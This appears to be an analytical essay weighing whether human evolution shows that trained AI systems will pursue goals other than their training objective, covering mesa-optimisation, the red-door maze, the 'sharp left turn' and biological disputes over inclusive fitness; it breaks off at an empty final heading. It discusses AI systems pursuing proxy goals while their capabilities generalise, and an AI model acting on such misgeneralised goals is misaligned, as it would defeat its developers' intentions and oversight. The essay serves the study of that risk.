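# What human evolution can and cannot tell us about the goals of trained AI systems

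## What is the argument from human evolution to AI goals?

Over millions of years, natural selection favoured genes that spread copies of themselves, yet it produced humans, who use contraception, eat for pleasure and mostly do not care how common their genes are. Many writers on AI risk infer that a system trained to score well on some measure may likewise end up wanting something else. This evolution argument appears in technical papers, online essays and a popular 2025 book. Some writers use it to make an abstract worry easier to grasp, while others treat it as the best evidence anyone has about how advanced AI will turn out.

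### Selection and inclusive fitness

Natural selection occurs wherever organisms differ in heritable ways that affect how many offspring they have. Traits that help organisms reproduce then become more common. Nobody directs this process, and it involves no foresight.

The simplest measure of fitness is a count of an organism's own offspring, but the count leaves out relatives, who carry copies of many of the same genes. Worker ants are the standard puzzle. Most of them never reproduce, and yet the genes that build workers persist. Rubin (2024), in *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection*, gives species with non-reproducing members as an example of something that seems at first to run against Darwin. The biologist W. D. Hamilton published the usual answer in 1964, which was to count effects on relatives as well. An organism's inclusive fitness is its effect on the spread of its genes, counting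 its own offspring and its effects on relatives' offspring, weighted by relatedness. Hamilton's rule gives the condition under which a gene for helping a relative will spread:

*r* × *b* > *c*

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper loses, *b* is the number the relative gains, and *r* is the relatedness between them. For a full sister *r* is one half, so selection favors giving up one child if the sister gains more than two. For a first cousin *r* is one eighth, so the cousin must gain more than eight. Relatedness in this sense depends on the gene variants that differ within one breeding population, where a sister has an even chance of sharing any given variant, and not on the overall share of DNA that two animals have in common. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the writer most responsible for the evolution argument, makes this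 distinction in his 2007 essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, noting that even chimpanzees share about 95% of a person's genes.

### Training objectives and gradient descent

Engineers do not write out the behaviour of a modern AI system. They choose a neural network, which is a large mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and they choose a training objective, the score by which a training process adjusts the network. For a language model in its first phase of training, the score depends on how much probability the model gave to the word that actually came next in a piece of text. Gradient descent then works out, for every parameter at once, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have improved the score, and moves each one a little in the better direction. If θ stands for all the parameters and L(θ) for the loss, a score where lower is better,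 a single step is

θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old))

where ∇L is the list of slopes, one per parameter, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Training repeats this an enormous number of times.

Reinforcement learning is the variant for tasks where nobody can supply the right answer in advance. The system acts, for example by making a move in a game or writing a solution to a problem, and receives a number called a reward. Training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. The training objective here is the expected total reward.

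In both cases the score is part of the training program, and only the parameters remain once training is over. Whether those parameters contain anything that amounts to a goal, and which goal, is a separate question. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish what a system is optimised *to do* from what, if anything, it optimises *for*. A bottle cap keeps water in because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself does no searching. They reserve the word "optimizer" for a system that internally searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. They call the training objective the base objective, and the objective inside a learned optimiser, if there is one, the mesa-objective (from a Greek word they gloss as "below"). On this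 account, people are optimisers because they plan, while plants are not, because they only follow rules of thumb produced by natural selection.

A proxy is something an agent wants that went along with the selected or trained objective in the past. A change of environment is a move to conditions unlike those of selection or training, where pursuing the proxy may no longer serve the objective. Taste is the usual example. Yudkowsky's essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* describes how, fifty thousand years ago, taste buds led people to sugar and fat, which were scarce and valuable. Taste buds have stayed the same while calories have become cheap, so the same preference now leads to ice cream and overeating.

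### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Natural selection optimised the ancestors of present-day humans for inclusive fitness.
2. Humans do not pursue inclusive fitness. They pursue proxies, and go on pursuing them where the proxies no longer serve it.
3. Training an AI system on an objective resembles natural selection in the respects that produced this result.
4. So a trained AI system may pursue something other than its training objective. (In the strong version, it probably or almost certainly will.)

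Kaj Sotala gives a shorter version in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), which goes directly from the first two premises to the conclusion about AI. Sotala then disputes both premises, the first as technically incorrect and the second as at least misleading. People often put the argument this way, but it leaves out the third premise. Without that premise, the first two are only about humans and don't support a conclusion about AI. The third premise is also the vaguest, because it doesn't specify "the respects that produced this result". Anyone who relies on the argument needs to explain what those respects were.

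*The Problem*, a 2025 statement of MIRI's position, follows Hubinger and colleagues in separating outer alignment, which is choosing a training objective that captures what the programmers want, from inner alignment, which is getting the system to pursue that objective at all. Stories about badly worded wishes illustrate failures of outer alignment. The argument from human evolution is meant to show that inner alignment can fail, since inclusive fitness is assumed to have been a definite target and people still ended up wanting other things. If the argument works, it applies even when engineers have chosen exactly the right training objective.

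A system could depart from its training objective in some small or harmless way, so the conclusion does not imply disaster. After some readers resisted the claim that people do not maximise fitness, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, distinguished two claims in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). The modest one is that humans do not literally optimise for inclusive fitness and regularly trade it away for other things. The more controversial one, which a reader can doubt while accepting the first, is that if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include inclusive fitness, the future would not be especially good.

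### The maze with red doors

It is easier to see how proxies work in an example without biology. Hubinger and colleagues imagine using reinforcement learning to train an agent to find its way through mazes. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In the training mazes, every door is red and nothing else is. A second rule, which nobody wrote down, would therefore give the same rewards: 1 for reaching something red and 0 otherwise. After training, the agent faces new mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

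| Where the agent ends up | Score for "reach a door" | Score for "reach something red" |
|---|---|---|
| Training maze, at a red door | 1 | 1 |
| Training maze, anywhere else | 0 | 0 |
| New maze, at a blue door | 1 | 0 |
| New maze, at a red object | 0 | 1 |

The first two rows cover all of the agent's training, and the two columns are identical in those rows. Reinforcement learning uses only the reward, and an agent that heads for doors collects the same rewards in every training maze as one that heads for red things. Longer training in the same mazes would therefore not favour either agent. Which one emerges must depend on something else, perhaps the structure of the network, the order in which training finds solutions, or colour being easier to detect than the shape of a door. Hubinger and colleagues would call the result robust alignment if the agent reliably went to the blue doors,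 and pseudo-alignment if it reliably went to the red objects.

In the second case, the agent crosses the new maze as skilfully as it crossed the old ones but arrives at the wrong place. This is much more worrying than an agent that gets lost. The paper describes the danger as being that a system's "capabilities might generalize while its objective does not."

In the human case, doors correspond to inclusive fitness, and redness to sex or sweetness. The analogy is imperfect in at least two ways. First, the two rules in the maze agree exactly during training, while sex and sugar were only ever rough guides to reproduction, even for hunter-gatherers. Second, somebody else paints the doors blue in the maze, but people changed their own environment by making things like condoms and ice cream, partly through abilities that had evolved through selection. This second difference matters for the stronger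 versions of the argument, in which a system's own growing competence takes it outside the conditions in which its proxies worked.

The maze is also a thought experiment. It shows that the training score can fail to distinguish the intended goal from others, but not how often training produces the wrong one.

### Three uses and who makes them

Writers have put the human case to three uses, and these need very different amounts of support.

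When the evolution analogy is used as an illustration, it only has to make an idea clear. A reader who understands why people like ice cream will more easily follow the discussion of base objectives and mesa-objectives, even if the biology turned out to be a little wrong.

To serve as an existence proof, the human case has to be real. If selection did optimise humans for inclusive fitness and humans do pursue other things, then this one case disproves the general rule "optimise hard enough for X and you will get an agent that wants X". But the case involves natural selection, so the claim that gradient descent can also produce an agent that wants something other than X requires some version of the third premise.

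For the human case to be evidence that divergence is likely or nearly certain, all three premises must hold, the third in a strong form. We also need some reason to think that the human outcome was typical of such processes.

The oldest statements of the idea are about organisms, not AI. The phrase "adaptation-executers" comes from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, whose 1992 chapter Yudkowsky credits in his essay of November 2007. People inherit adaptations that worked for their ancestors and act on them whether or not they still work, much as a screwdriver made for one kind of screw does not reshape itself to fit another. Yudkowsky writes that nobody who was deliberately maximising the spread of their genes would eat a cookie unless they were starving. In the companion essay on "godshatter", he imagines such a person, who has sex only to reproduce and gives up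 sweet food as soon as it becomes harmful.

In that companion essay, Yudkowsky also asks why evolution did not produce such people. He attributes this mainly to the stupidity of evolution, and adds that a human engineer would have noticed the problem and written the real goal in directly. That advantage may not carry over to current AI systems, because nobody now builds them by writing out their goals as code. Gradient descent adjusts numbers until the behaviour scores well, which is much closer to what selection does.

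Hubinger and colleagues brought the example into the technical literature in 2019. In their terms, evolution is a base optimiser, human brains are mesa-optimisers, and a decision not to have children is a possible example of behaviour that serves the brain's objective at the expense of evolution's. In a footnote, they write that the real situation is more complicated and that they "do not expect our analogy to live up to intense scrutiny." They offer it as an "evocative analogy", which is the first use, and "to some extent, an existence proof", which is a hedged form of the second. They refer the reader to more careful arguments later in the paper. In another footnote, they say they hope to replace the earlier term "optimization daemons", which grew out of discussions of humans and evolution, because it makes the systems sound too much like people. Their case for worrying about AI rests on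 an analysis of training tasks and learning algorithms and does not depend on the paragraph about evolution.

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's, will kill everyone. Its sixteenth item argues that because humans do not pursue inclusive fitness, training hard on an exact objective does not by itself put that objective into the system. Yudkowsky thinks this is enough to defeat any safety plan that assumes it does. The item then goes further, calling the human result "the only case we know about" and claiming that there are deep theoretical reasons to expect it to happen again. An earlier item bases a forecast on when human behavior diverged from inclusive fitness. Yudkowsky places the divergence in a fast burst of technology that included contraception, well after the start of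 farming, which he dates to about 40,000 years into humanity's 50,000-year rise. He therefore expects many of an AI's safe-looking properties to fail at about the same time, after a sharp gain in ability. He anticipates the objection that gradient descent differs from natural selection, and replies that people who raise it are neglecting the only observed case of an outer process producing a general intelligence.

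Yudkowsky gives the theoretical reasons in the twenty-first item. A false belief leads to false predictions, so training keeps correcting it. But training does not penalise a goal that departs from the training objective only in cases that never come up during training. This is the general form of the red-door maze example. Yudkowsky adds that skill doesn't have the same problem, because there is roughly one right way to understand the world and no comparable single answer about what to want. He concludes that capabilities generalise further than alignment does. The asymmetry is plausible, and it explains how a wrong goal could survive training, but not how often that would happen. Training might still favour the intended goal for some reason other than the score, just as the maze agent might happen to have learned about doors.

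Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, published the same year, calls the human case the "central analogy" for the sharp left turn, his name for the point at which an AI's abilities begin to work far outside its training conditions but its good behaviour does not carry over. Apes eat because they are hungry and could not eat for the sake of their genes, because they have no concept of genes. Their human descendants have the concept and still do not eat for that reason. Soares says that alignment will "predictably" fail in the same way, and in a related dispute about how suddenly abilities arrive, he appeals to humans as the one real example of intelligence being developed. "Analogy" was also the cautious term used in 2019, but his conclusion is much stronger than an illustration could support. He grants that engineers who can foresee the difficulty have better odds than natural selection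 had. A commenter under the post replied that any successful alignment method will have to exploit some difference between AI development and evolution, so pointing to humans without sorting the similarities from the differences cannot show which methods would work. This objection seems right, and it concerns the missing third premise.

*The Problem* also combines cautious framing with a firm conclusion. It states flatly that AI systems "won't wind up pursuing the objectives they're trained to pursue," then introduces the example of sweet and fatty foods "by way of analogy." To its credit, it specifies what natural selection and deep learning have in common. It concedes that deep learning is much less random, but says that both find minimally adequate, simple solutions first and then build on them. Someone who knows both processes could check that claim.

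The best-known version is "You Don't Get What You Train For", the fourth chapter of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It opens with two aliens, Klurl and Trapaucius, who watch apes on the savannah and try to predict what their descendants will value. According to a Bucknell University course post on the chapter, an observer who knew only how humans were "trained" could never have guessed that they would like ice cream. SuperSummary's study guide to the book adds that people tend to prefer ice cream to honeyed and salted bear fat, which has more calories, and that some go out of their way to eat sucralose, a sweetener with practically no calories. The moral, according to the guide, is that there is no reliable relationship between what an AI is trained for and what it ends up wanting. *AGI Ruin* claimed that the system will want something other than the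 training objective. The chapter goes further and claims that nobody can work out beforehand what it will want.

Yudkowsky and Soares are more guarded in the book's online supplement. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* recommends using narrow biological analogies with care and lists differences between evolution and training. The main one is that natural selection had to encode everything in a small genome, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly. Yudkowsky and Soares do not take these differences as grounds for optimism. They suggest that people are often sincerely kind and honest partly because a small genome could more easily build real friends than skilful impostors, and gradient descent is under no such pressure. The book's position therefore depends on training resembling evolution in its blind adjustment towards a required outward behaviour, but differing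 from it in how much room it has to store what it learns. These claims are consistent, but a general likeness between training and evolution is not enough to support the third premise. Each similarity or difference has to be argued for separately, along with its effect on the trained system's goals.

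## Was inclusive fitness ever evolution's objective?

The evolution argument starts from the premise that natural selection optimised human ancestors for inclusive fitness. Biologists dispute this premise, though writers on AI tend to treat it as settled. Birch (2015), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, describes a rift between ecology and population genetics. Ecologists often build their models on the assumption that selection maximises fitness. Most population geneticists, who work out mathematically how gene frequencies change, doubt that this assumption can be justified.

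Part of the trouble is that "selection maximises fitness" can mean different things. It can mean that selection raises the average fitness of a population, which is false in general. It can also mean that individual organisms end up behaving as if they were trying to maximise their fitness, which has better support, though only as an approximation. The evolution argument relies on something like the claim about individuals, but people usually picture a process steadily raising a score, which fits the claim about averages.

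### Average fitness can fall

The prisoner's dilemma, a standard two-player game, gives a simple counterexample to the claim about averages. Each player either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Let these payoffs be numbers of offspring, let every animal inherit its strategy from a single parent, and let partners meet at random. If a share *p* of the population cooperates, the average numbers of offspring are

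cooperator: 3*p*

defector: 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p*

The defector is ahead by 1 + *p*, which is positive whatever *p* is. So once a mutation introduces a defector into a population of cooperators, defectors spread until no cooperators remain. Selection alone thus lowers the population's average, 1 + 3*p* − *p*², from 3 to 1.

Real organisms can get into the same position. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Sotala uses a textbook example about bushes. A bush that grows a trunk shades its neighbours and takes their water, so trees replace bushes. But growing a trunk takes a lot of resources, and once every plant is a tree, they shade one another and produce less fruit than the bushes did.

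Natural selection can lower a population's average fitness without contradicting the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the geneticist R. A. Fisher published in 1930. The theorem states that the increase in average fitness due to natural selection equals the genetic variance in fitness, meaning how much fitness varies for heritable reasons. Variance is never negative, so the theorem seems to imply that selection can never lower the average. But it covers only part of the change in average fitness, as Gardner (2017) explains in *The purpose of adaptation*, following George Price's 1972 reading of the theorem.

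The split is easy to compute in the game. If half the population cooperates at first, cooperators average 1.5 offspring and defectors 3, so the overall average is 2.25 and cooperators make up a third of the next generation. If each type kept the same average, the overall average would rise by 0.25 to 2.5. Fisher's theorem describes this rise, which equals the variance (0.5625) divided by the average (2.25). But both types now have fewer offspring because there are fewer cooperators to benefit from, and the actual new average is about 1.89, or 0.61 below 2.5. Fisher classed losses of this kind as "deterioration of the environment".

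Gardner thinks this partial result is the valuable one because it isolates the part of evolution that produces adaptation and correctly predicts that selfishness will spread. In his view, the population geneticists refuted only the idea that adaptation works for the good of the species. Birch, by contrast, concludes that the theorem does not establish a biologically meaningful principle of maximisation. His conclusion is hard to dispute in the example, because selection made the defectors common and so caused the deterioration just as much as the improvement. The problem also arises outside social games. Birch cites a 1964 model by P. A. P. Moran in which two genes jointly affect fitness and average fitness falls, because offspring inherit new combinations of genes that may work worse than their parents' did.

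### What organisms appear designed to do

Defenders of fitness maximisation can accept all of this, because their claim is about organisms. The most ambitious attempt to prove it is the biologist Alan Grafen's "formal Darwinism" project. Grafen tries to prove links between an equation for how gene frequencies change and a mathematical definition of choosing the best available strategy. If the links are strong enough, a biologist may treat an animal as though it were solving an optimisation problem, even though no animal does the calculation. Birch thinks this attempt falls short too. Sickle-cell disease illustrates the kind of difficulty involved. People with one copy of the sickle-cell variant resist malaria, while people with two copies develop a serious disease. Where malaria is common, selection keeps both variants in circulation, so even a stable population keeps producing children whose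 bodies are far from the best available.

Another question is which kind of fitness organisms would maximise. Gardner's case for inclusive fitness depends on what an individual can control. An animal may have many offspring because it carries a gene for helping and lives among relatives who carry the same gene and help it. The gene is then correlated with high personal fitness, even though its direct effect is to lower it. Inclusive fitness leaves out the help an animal receives and counts only what the animal itself brings about. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, turn this argument into two conditions. Selection can maximise a quantity only if individuals fully control it and selection favours genes that increase it. They argue that inclusive fitness meets both conditions and that a recent rival measure meets neither. Even so, they treat the idea that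 organisms look designed to maximise fitness as an approximation, though an "incredibly useful" one.

The main challenge to inclusive fitness came from Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson (2010) at Harvard. They argued in *The evolution of eusociality* that ordinary models of selection explain insect societies more simply and that biologists could do without inclusive fitness. More than 100 biologists signed a reply saying that inclusive fitness is as general as the genetic theory of natural selection. Allen, Nowak and Wilson (2013) then disputed that generality in *Limitations of inclusive fitness*. Calculating inclusive fitness requires splitting each animal's offspring into amounts caused by different individuals and adding them up, and often no such split exists.

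In the prisoner's dilemma above, cooperating costs an animal 2 offspring if its partner cooperates (3 instead of 5) but only 1 if its partner defects (0 instead of 1), so Hamilton's rule has no single cost *c* to use. Defenders of inclusive fitness can always fit average costs and benefits to the data with a regression. Allen and colleagues reply that a regression finds correlations and may get the causes backwards. They imagine a "hanger-on" that seeks out successful partners and has no effect on them. The regression counts the partner's success as a benefit from the hanger-on and classifies the hanger-on as a cooperator. They conclude that evolution has no universal design principle. Nowak and Allen (2015), in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant*, add that inclusive fitness does not exist for most evolutionary processes.

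Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, tries to reconcile the two camps, and I​n the main succeeds. He accepts that the adding-up assumption is rarely exactly true. It is nearly true, however, when the competing variants differ only slightly. Suppose the animals in the game cooperate with some probability, *x* for one animal and *y* for its partner. The first animal's expected payoff is then

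1 − *x* + 4*y* − *xy*

Only the last term prevents a clean split between what the animal does and what its partner does. If both are mutants who cooperate one percentage point more often than everyone else, the part of that term that cannot be split is 0.01 × 0.01, or one ten-thousandth of an offspring. The critics see no reason to assume that selection usually works on such small differences. Birch's answer draws on Fisher, who compared adaptation to focusing a microscope by turning the knob in a random direction. A tiny turn has about an even chance of helping, while a large one will probably overshoot. Complex organs and behaviours therefore probably accumulated through small changes, which are the cases where inclusive fitness works.

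Defenders of inclusive fitness have also changed their position. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, concede that other quantities predict gene frequencies in a wider range of models. Nobody in this dispute thinks animals want inclusive fitness. When biologists say that an animal acts as if it were maximising something, they are describing how well its traits suit the conditions that shaped them. A taste for sugar among people short of calories is an example. The biologists' claim is thus compatible with the second premise of the evolution argument, that humans pursue proxies.

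### One lineage, two kinds of success

Even when an organism has no relatives to weigh and no partners to exploit, "fitness" can refer to different quantities, and maximising one can require different behaviour from maximising another. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in a discussion of AI agents whose assigned task can conflict with rules of conduct. The model applies equally well to organisms. Copies of an agent choose between two actions, A and B. The environment rewards A in 80 percent of generations and B in the other 20 percent, and the rewarded action is the same for every copy in a generation. Each copy that takes the rewarded action produces a fixed number of new copies, and the rest produce none.

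A single copy does best by choosing A, which succeeds 80 percent of the time. But if every copy chooses A, the whole lineage dies in the first generation that rewards B. A lineage that sends 80 percent of its copies to A and 20 percent to B always has survivors. Its copies succeed only 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68), but Brennan and colleagues prove that no other fixed division makes a lineage grow faster in the long run. The table shows the calculation for two offspring per success and a typical run of ten generations, eight rewarding A and two rewarding B.

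| Share of copies choosing A | Average success rate of a copy | Size of lineage after ten generations (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 0 |
| 90% | 74% | 4.4 |
| 80% | 68% | 6.9 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.0 |

Always choosing A is still the better strategy if fitness means the expected number of descendants. Averaged over every possible run of ten generations, the all-A lineage multiplies about 110-fold and the 80/20 lineage only about 22-fold. But the all-A lineage goes extinct in 89 percent of runs, and its average comes entirely from the other 11 percent, in which B never comes up and the lineage grows 1,024-fold.

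The result depends on all copies sharing the same draw. If each copy had its own draw, losses would average out within every generation, and choosing A every time would be best. If all copies share a draw in half of the generations, it is best to choose A 88 percent of the time. Brennan and colleagues say that both policies result from optimisation and that "what differs is the objective being optimized and the unit of selection."

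An observer who assumed the objective was expected offspring would see a fifth of these agents choose B and wrongly conclude that selection had failed to make them want the right thing. People who say that humans have diverged from evolution's objective risk the same mistake unless they specify which quantity they mean. They would reach one conclusion if they measured the success of the whole species and another if they measured the success of single genes, some of which spread while harming the body that carries them.

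### Target or measurement?

Sotala's objection is more radical, because it denies that fitness of any kind was evolution's target. Sotala imagines breeding 100 moths for a light colour. Each moth carries two copies of a gene that has a light and a dark version; 36 moths have two light copies, 48 have one of each and 16 have two dark copies. The breeder lets all of the first group mate, three quarters of the mixed group and half of the dark group. If each light copy in the starting population leaves an average of 45 copies in the next generation, each dark copy leaves 32.5. These numbers are the fitnesses of the two versions, and the gap between them only measures how strongly the breeding favoured lightness. The breeder wanted light moths, so it would be strange to say that the breeder was optimising for those fitnesses.

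The arithmetic is the same if birds do the selecting, and what birds select for changes. Pale moths were better hidden in England until factory soot made dark ones safer, and pale ones recovered when the air cleared. In some bacteria, the favoured traits cycle. A strain that makes a toxin and its antidote kills off its rivals. Making the toxin then wastes energy, because every survivor is immune. Once no bacteria make the toxin, making the antidote wastes energy too, and once the antidote is gone, the toxin becomes useful again. Sotala concludes that selection favoured a long series of particular traits, so we should expect people to pursue those particular things and have no reason to expect them to pursue fitness. An AI developer, by contrast, can keep the same criterion throughout training, so Sotala thinks the human case may even be weak evidence that AI systems will go on doing what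 developers selected them to do.

In a long reply beneath the essay, a commenter accepts nearly all the biology but denies that it matters. A breeder could choose "light" or "dark" at random and arrange the matings to suit. In nature, the surroundings determine which colour helps moths survive and reproduce, and that colour spreads. Survival and reproduction therefore explain both the shift to dark moths and the shift back, which a preference for a colour cannot. The commenter also points to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from the AI company DeepMind. A tactic that beats weak opponents early in training stops working once the opponents learn to defend against it, so the favoured behaviour changes there too. Most importantly, the argument requires drives that spread because of their past effects, persist, and now have different effects, but it does not require a fixed objective.

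Sotala answered that AlphaGo's training at least rewards winning throughout, whereas the bacteria are selected first for a trait and then against it. But Sotala accepted the modest version of the argument, that behaviour may drift from its original purpose by some unknown amount. Sotala still objected to a stronger version, that the human record shows an AI's behaviour will become practically unrecognisable.

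The reply seems to me to have the better case on the biology, and Birch's work on inclusive fitness helps show why. Birch describes a social behaviour that evolves in stages. Selection first increases the benefits an animal gets for itself, then increases the benefits it gives to relatives, and finally reduces the cost of giving them. The trait under selection changes at each stage, but the mutants that spread are always those that raise the actor's inclusive fitness, even in the middle stage, when the actor's own number of offspring falls. So the standard for what counts as an improvement can stay stable while the favoured traits change. This standard holds only approximately, and only for small changes, but it is more than a label biologists give the winner afterwards.

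### Fitness and a written loss function

Even a stable standard differs greatly from a training objective. A loss function exists before training starts. An engineer can compute it for any network, including networks that training will never produce, and use it after training to evaluate the finished system. It also gives gradient descent a steepest slope to follow, and selection has no equivalent. According to *Wright’s Adaptive Landscape, Fisher’s Fundamental Theorem*, populations climb towards higher fitness only under particular conditions, and even then usually not by the steepest route.

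Nobody wrote fitness down as an objective for evolution, and a variant's fitness depends on its surroundings and on which other variants are present. For example, the same defector has 5 offspring among cooperators and 1 among defectors. Sotala remarks that whatever selection favours ends up with the highest fitness by definition, which is true of fitness measured afterwards. Biologists can also predict fitness. Gardner describes how they work out what the best-adapted animal would do in given circumstances, compare it with real animals, and correct the model where the two disagree. But they have to specify the circumstances first. No general formula assigned a fitness to using contraception in a modern city before anyone lived in one.

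The contrast is less sharp for some kinds of AI. A system that trains against copies of itself has a fixed scoring rule, but which moves score well depends on its opponents, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Brennan and colleagues also point out that customers give the next job to the agent that completed the last one, which is a form of selection even though nobody wrote a loss function for it.

The first premise therefore has to say roughly that, in the environments where human ancestors lived, selection favoured heritable traits, including motives, whose effects spread the underlying genes better than the available alternatives did, and that inclusive fitness approximately measures those effects. Most of the evolution argument survives this change. The human case still works as an illustration. If the second premise holds, it is also still an existence proof, though of the narrower claim that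 a process can select agents for having a certain effect without producing agents who want that effect.

Selection never had an exact objective, so human evolution cannot stand in for training on one, which is how Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* uses it. The claim *AGI Ruin* makes about such training needs support from reasoning like the example of the maze with red doors, where the reward was exact and never changed. That example counts equally against Sotala's optimism, because a constant reward removes one way for goals to go wrong but can still fit more than one goal.

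This is a bigger problem for the strong version of the argument, which infers from humans that AI systems will end up far from their training objective. That inference depends on how far humans ended up from evolution's objective, and the distance depends on which quantity we count as the objective.

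## Do humans really fail to pursue inclusive fitness?

The second premise of the evolution argument, that humans do not pursue inclusive fitness, can mean at least three things. It can mean that people do not value the spread of their genes, that they leave fewer descendants than they could, or that in modern conditions they fall so far short that the human case is a clear failure. Writers on both sides move between these meanings, so one can point to condoms and another to the billions of people alive, and both can think the answer is obvious.

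### What people want

Yudkowsky notes in *Thou Art Godshatter* that nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century, so it is almost trivially true that people before then did not value it. A fairer test is whether people want something close to fitness that a hunter-gatherer could have understood, such as having as many surviving grandchildren as possible. Some people apparently have wanted this. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell cites the old command to "be fruitful and multiply" and the nobility's talk of bloodlines as signs of a drive to procreate that goes deeper than the pursuit of pleasure.

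Soares accepts that people care about their children but argues that this differs from caring about genes. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, he asks whether you would agree to be killed and replaced by an entity, built from your atoms, that did nothing but spread your genes as effectively as possible. Someone who valued only inclusive fitness should consider this close to the best possible offer, but most people would find it abhorrent. He also asks whether parents would think almost everything of value had been lost if their children moved to silicon and no longer had genomes.

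The question about silicon children seems the better test. People may refuse the replacement because they don't want to die, and we would learn little from that about how they regard their genes. In the silicon case, the child remains and only the DNA is gone. Adoption is an everyday version of this, since adoptive parents love children who never had their genes.

Soares concedes that no small change to human psychology would raise a person's fitness dramatically, because selection should already have produced any such change. This is doubtful now, though it may have been true of hunter-gatherers. A man who donates sperm can have many children with almost no effort or expense, and each carries half of his genes, just like a child he raises. If men wanted inclusive fitness, they would compete to donate and pay heavily for the chance. Instead, sperm banks usually have to pay donors.

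### How many descendants people leave

A low birth rate does not by itself show that people leave fewer descendants than they could. Mace, in *When not to have another baby*, points out that maximising reproductive success is not the same as maximising births. A couple who have ten children and lose eight have done worse than a couple who have four and raise them all. Biologists call this the trade-off between quantity and quality, where "quality" means how well the offspring survive and reproduce. Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, found evidence of this trade-off among Finns of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The clergy were legally obliged to keep accurate records of births and deaths, so the researchers could count each woman's grandchildren as well as her children.

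Behavioural ecologists have found that people in small-scale and pre-industrial societies do fairly well by this standard. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, cite some evidence that family sizes in traditional societies are close to the local optimum, and reports from a range of pre-industrial societies that men with more wealth or status had more children. Turke and Betzig (1985) found that people on Ifaluk, a Pacific atoll with 446 residents, valued wealth and status and sought them whenever they could. Where wealth and status bring more children, people who seek them are pursuing a good proxy for fitness without having to think about fitness itself.

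That link weakened or reversed when birth rates fell. Liu and Lummaa (2013) describe a decline from more than four children per woman to about two, though in Africa the decline had begun only about three decades earlier. They date biologists' interest in it to 1986, when Daniel Vining pointed out that high-status families in modern societies were not turning their resources into more children. Part of Vining's puzzle may come from combining different groups. *Ecological variation in wealth–fertility relationships in Mongolia* reports that reproductive fitness among women past childbearing age was lowest in cities but rose with wealth in every region. If richer people tend to live in cities, national averages can show richer women having fewer children even though they have more than their poorer neighbours. This does not explain why city families are so small.

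Recent fertility rates are historically low. A commenter under Cannell's essay put the world rate at 2.3 children per woman, slightly above the replacement rate of about 2.1 that keeps a population steady. In 2012, Goodman and colleagues wrote that more than half of the world's people lived in populations with fertility below that replacement rate.

Small families could still be good for fitness in the long run. Parents with two children can spend more on each, and if the advantage passes down the generations, they might eventually have more descendants than parents with six. According to *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, many early studies of low fertility were theoretical accounts of whether it could raise long-run fitness, and few looked at what people did. Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002), in *Evolutionary approach to below replacement fertility*, concluded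 that it does not, and that modern people have fewer children and more wealth than would maximise fitness. Kaplan had earlier tested the idea on men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. Goodman and colleagues report that smaller families there did not make up for their size by producing children who had more children themselves. But the Albuquerque study followed only one further generation and used an opportunistic sample.

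Goodman and colleagues used much better data, from Sweden. They used national registers to trace all the biological descendants, up to the end of 2009, of 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929. Many of those descendants were still young, so the researchers estimated how many more children each would have, given age, sex and children so far. They multiplied this number by the descendant's relatedness to the original cohort member and added up the results. For example, a grandchild expected to have 1.6 more children counts for 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.4.

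Fitness rose with family size in a nearly straight line, without levelling off even among the largest families. If moderate restraint increased fitness, fitness would have peaked at some middle number of children and then fallen. The pattern was the same for people from richer and poorer backgrounds. Cohort members had 1.7 children on average, far below the number that would have maximised their fitness. The number of children correlated with the long-run fitness estimate at 0.84, and the number of grandchildren at 0.97.

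Small families did help descendants in other ways. Children from families with one or two children had school marks a third of a standard deviation higher than those from families with seven or more, and they were more likely to enter university and earned more. Some of these advantages lasted to the great-grandchildren. The benefit was largest for families that were already well off. So the Swedes' restraint improved their descendants' social position but reduced their own fitness.

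The researchers in this study had no genetic data and could not assign family sizes at random. The people who had six children may have been those best able to raise six, in which case others who tried would have done worse. The measure also leaves out help to relatives other than direct descendants. But a child shares half of a parent's genes and a full sibling's child only a quarter, so anyone who forgoes one child would have to help full siblings have two additional children to make up for the loss. A whole population cannot do this when the siblings are also having small families.

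### Has selection succeeded or failed with humans?

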